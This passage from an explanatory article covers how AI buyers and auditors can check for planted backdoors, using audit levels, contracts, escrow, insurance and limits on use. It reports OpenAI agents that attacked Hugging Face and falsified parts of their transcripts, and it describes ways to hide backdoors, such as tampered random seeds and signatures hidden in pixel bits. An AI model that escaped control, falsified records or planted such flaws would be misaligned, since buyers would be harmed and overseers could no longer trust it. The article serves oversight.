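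In December 2025, the White House budget office implemented the order in memorandum M-26-04. The office told agencies to obtain documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model, its data or the system around it. An agency can run its own tests and choose its own testers, at its own expense. It learns how the model was trained mostly from the vendor's summaries.

An earlier memorandum, M-25-22, told agencies to forbid vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial models without consent. An agency can write this ban into a contract but would struggle to detect a violation without the vendor's training records.

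These terms give an agency a remedy when a model visibly misbehaves, but they don't help the agency find a flaw that appears only on inputs someone has secretly altered.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much an audit can establish. The scale's cost figures are very rough estimates. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits.

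| Level | Duration and access | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks, with queries to the model and company documents | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months, with some internal outputs, logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training |
| AAL-3 | Years, with all weights, detailed logs and evidence of training | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
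| AAL-4 | Continuous, with training data, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | New methods of evasion, compromised hardware and flaws in cryptographic tools |

Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing audits at AAL-1. They recommended that level as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought both might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon.

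At AAL-1, the auditor relies on the company's own statements about training. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the examined model is the one in use. Neither level assumes that the company is trying to deceive the auditor. In an interview, Brundage calls the need for deception-proof evaluations the "Volkswagen problem" (Rozenshtein and Brundage 2026), after the carmaker whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

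The two highest levels are meant to expose deception, but mainly secret training runs, hidden models and missing records. A developer could still plant the Fourier backdoor in a fully disclosed run. The methods listed for AAL-4 include hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs, but not control over the random seed.

Brundage and colleagues write that an audit at the highest level can rule out significant deception, though they also say that no system gives an absolute guarantee. The claim about deception is too strong for planted backdoors unless the auditor also reviews the training recipe and knows where the random numbers came from.

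They also propose that a certificate lapse when the model or its use changes materially. A buyer could write this into a contract by making payment conditional on a current certificate for the exact version in use. The Decoder reports that demand from large customers and insurers could push AI companies towards outside audits even without a law.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents shows how far audit practice is from the upper levels. In July 2026, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let in three outside researchers, who spent six days at its offices over three visits. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

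METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

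OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigation covered records of what the agents did, but the agreement excluded how their behaviour arose in training, how well the company's safeguards worked, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

The researchers interviewed nine OpenAI employees and received about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had restricted the model and that its own researchers could not query it either.

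OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't check this themselves, but METR saw the redacted material.

OpenAI also selected the evidence, which could have been a serious weakness. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The researchers then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. Any auditor can use this method when a developer holds two sets of records that should match.

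The records were not fully reliable because the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers found no large-scale falsification but could not rule it out.

METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The three researchers could not read all the transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR says the model made errors and might have misled the researchers without their noticing. The researchers warned that this reliance could weaken the investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

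Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. METR considers the investigation an excellent precedent because OpenAI shared so much raw material so early. Both views are reasonable. The researchers learned a great deal about one incident, but their work gives a buyer almost no assurance about planted flaws in the models OpenAI sells.

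In November, OpenAI began a more regular programme of outside evaluations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, that will evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The protocols cover secure work on site, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

### Trade secrets and independence

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone who copies the weights has the whole product, and the training data may contain personal information. Even ordinary queries carry some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used queries to work out features of a model, extract training data or train a cheaper imitation.

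Other industries handle similar risks. Brundage and colleagues describe the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, whose members can see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would give them an unfair advantage. An AI auditor could likewise work on the developer's premises, on monitored computers, with penalties for leaks. Special hardware can let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs could also protect secrets, with the drawbacks described earlier.

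Auditors worry that secrecy gives the developer control over them. Developers often pay for audits and choose who carries them out. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work or future access. This pressure exists even without a fee. METR writes that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that concern about discouraging future investigations influenced how it handled drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

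Rules from financial auditing are hard to apply to AI. In other fields, it is a common warning sign when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one of them could easily provide more than that share of a specialist auditor's fees. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares and require everyone else to disclose them. They also called for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the audited company. AVERI's own $7.5 million in funding came partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder.

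The European Commission's evaluations avoid this conflict because the Commission chooses the experts. But independence doesn't help an auditor find a flaw that is infeasible to detect.

### When everyone has the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so trade secrets don't prevent inspection of the finished model. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report calling American companies' growing use of these Chinese models a security risk. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026).

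Companies use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. A buyer can check all three without trusting the developer. The buyer can also run the model on its own computers, so the developer can't see the buyer's data or quietly replace the model.

None of this rules out a planted flaw or shows how the developer trained the model. Under the EU's AI Act, developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't even have to prepare the technical documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

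The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. They warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years, which is a reason to act before anyone finds a flaw. A ban based on a model's origin makes that possible, but it also excludes clean models, and American developers could use the same techniques to hide flaws. A buyer who switches to a closed American model may trust the company and its legal system more, but can inspect less of the model.

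### Contract terms that require proof

A buyer who can't find a flaw may try to make the seller pay for it. The simplest way is a warranty, in which Snoogle promises that the classifier has no backdoor. But the bank can make a claim only if someone discovers the backdoor, and it may then have to show that Snoogle planted it, and not an intruder like the one who altered Juniper's code.

A penalty must be very large to deter a company from planting a backdoor that is unlikely to be traced to it. Suppose Snoogle can earn $1 million from its backdoor, and there is a 1% chance that anyone will discover it and prove who was responsible. The penalty would have to exceed $100 million to make cheating unprofitable, and a small company would go bankrupt before paying that much.

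The bank could avoid having to prove who is to blame for a flaw by asking for a warranty about the model's behaviour. For example, Snoogle might promise that changing the last digits of the requested amount will never reverse a decision. One pair of applications that differ only in those digits but receive different decisions would then prove a breach. But tiny changes also reverse the decisions of many honestly trained classifiers, so an honest developer might refuse to promise this for every input.

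Legal liability has similar limits. Strict liability holds developers responsible without proof of intent, so a victim does not have to show that someone planted the flaw. But the victim still has to notice the harm and trace it to the model. An applicant who is denied a loan because the bank's money went to Snoogle's customers is unlikely to do either.

Escrowed training records can help with attribution. Before delivery, Snoogle deposits its data, code, random seed and saved weights with a neutral third party, and gives the bank a hash of them. In a dispute, an expert opens the records and repeats the relevant training steps. Escrow also protects trade secrets, since nobody opens the records without cause.

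The deposit must include the seed and the program that expands it into random numbers. If Snoogle deposits only the tampered numbers, an expert who repeats the training will get exactly the delivered weights and miss the tampering. Escrow alone won't reveal a flaw that nobody suspects. A contract can address this by letting the expert open and replay a random sample of the training steps for every model, even without a dispute.

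### Sharing the losses

Insurance can cover a loss even if no one can say who caused it. For example, a policy might pay a bank whenever loan defaults exceed a stated level, so the bank would have to notice the defaults but not the backdoor in its lending model.

But the insurer can't tell clean models from tampered ones any better than the bank can, so it has to charge honest developers' customers for the risk that their models were tampered with. It also faces the risk of many losses at once. Suppose 100 banks each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million, which makes the expected total loss $10 million. If the banks' risks are independent, the insurer will rarely have to pay for more than three or four losses. If all the banks use the same model and one flaw affects all of them, the expected total is the same, but there is a 1% chance of losing $1 billion.

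With retained risk, the developer bears part of the loss, as issuers of mortgage securities must. Suppose Snoogle charges $3,000 to alter an application, and the resulting loan costs the bank $40,000 on average. If Snoogle has to cover 5% of all loan losses, each sale costs it $2,000 and it still makes a $1,000 profit. If it had to cover more than 7.5%, it would lose money on each sale.

This contract works even if nobody finds the backdoor, because it depends only on loan losses. It also gives Snoogle's managers a reason to watch for employees who might plant a backdoor for themselves. But an honest developer would also have to pay for ordinary defaults, and would raise its price. The contract fails if the harm doesn't appear in the figures it uses, such as when a backdoor leaks customers' data. It also won't deter someone who wants to cause damage more than to make money.

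### Making the flaw impossible or less useful

A contract can also require a joint coin toss for the random seed and a proof of training. Together these prevent some flaws, so nobody has to discover or attribute them. But they don't cover the data or the architecture, and few current buyers could get such a proof for a large model.

Limiting how a model is used works for any model. A bank might let the classifier approve loans of up to $5,000 by itself, at most 200 a day, and send larger loans to a human. Even if every approval were fraudulent, the bank could lose no more than $1 million a day. The bank could also remove unnecessary detail from applications. For example, rounding the brightness of each pixel in a scanned payslip would erase a signature hidden in the last bits. Snoogle could respond by hiding the signature in larger changes, but these are easier to see.

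Limits are harder to set for a model that writes code or controls other software, because a single bad output can do lasting damage. Running such a model without an internet connection stops it from sending data out directly, but it can still put a weakness into code that the company later uses elsewhere.

A buyer can also choose a model simple enough to check. Suppose a scorecard adds points for 20 yes-or-no facts about an applicant. A laptop can list the decisions for all 1,048,576 possible applications in seconds, and a reviewer can read the 20 point values and ask why each is there. Snoogle could still propose a bad rule, but finding it wouldn't require an infeasible computation.

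A small number of possible inputs, or a formula whose effects a person can follow, protects the buyer. A simple design is not enough, because the Fourier backdoor can be hidden in a network whose formula fits on one line. The bank may give up some accuracy, but it can measure the loss and compare it with the value of being able to check the model. The bank does not have this option where it needs a language model, because no scorecard can replace one.

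### The instruments compared

The table compares the instruments on the four things a buyer wants to know. "Ordinary flaws" are those that existing tests can find, unlike cryptographically hidden ones.

| Instrument | Is the model accurate? | Does it have a planted flaw? | Was it trained as agreed? | Is the audited model the one in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation powers | The Commission can test general-purpose models | Can reveal ordinary flaws | The Commission can demand documents, but has no proof that they are true | The Commission can inspect the hosting computers |
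| California's SB 53 | Developer's published account | No | No | No |
| Bills in Congress (not law) | Government evaluators could test it | Could reveal ordinary flaws | Possibly, with evaluators inside the company | Possibly, with evaluators inside the company |
| US federal purchase terms of 2025 | The agency can test outputs | No | Vendor's summaries only | No |
| AAL-1 audit | Limited tests | No, if the developer conceals it | Company's word | No |
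| AAL-2 audit | Auditor repeats some company tests | Can reveal ordinary flaws | Partly, from samples of records | Yes, unless the company deceives the auditor |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit (not yet available) | Extensive tests | Can reveal ordinary flaws | Largely, if the logs are sound | Yes, if the monitoring is sound |
| Published weights | Buyer can test | Can reveal ordinary flaws | No | Yes, if the buyer runs the model |
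| Warranty or liability | Pays for a measured shortfall | Pays only if someone finds the flaw or traces the harm | Pays only if someone proves a breach | Pays only if someone proves a switch |
| Insurance or retained risk | Covers measured losses | Covers measured losses even if nobody finds the flaw | No | No |
| Escrowed training records | No | Can help show who planted a known flaw | Yes, if an expert replays enough of the training | Buyer can compare hashes if it has the running file |
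| Jointly generated randomness | No | Rules out flaws that need tampered random numbers, given proof of its use | Settles only the source of randomness | No |
| Limits on use | No | Reduces the possible damage | No | No |
| Simple, readable model | Buyer can test | Buyer can check every rule | No, but the buyer can check the result | Yes, if the buyer runs the model |
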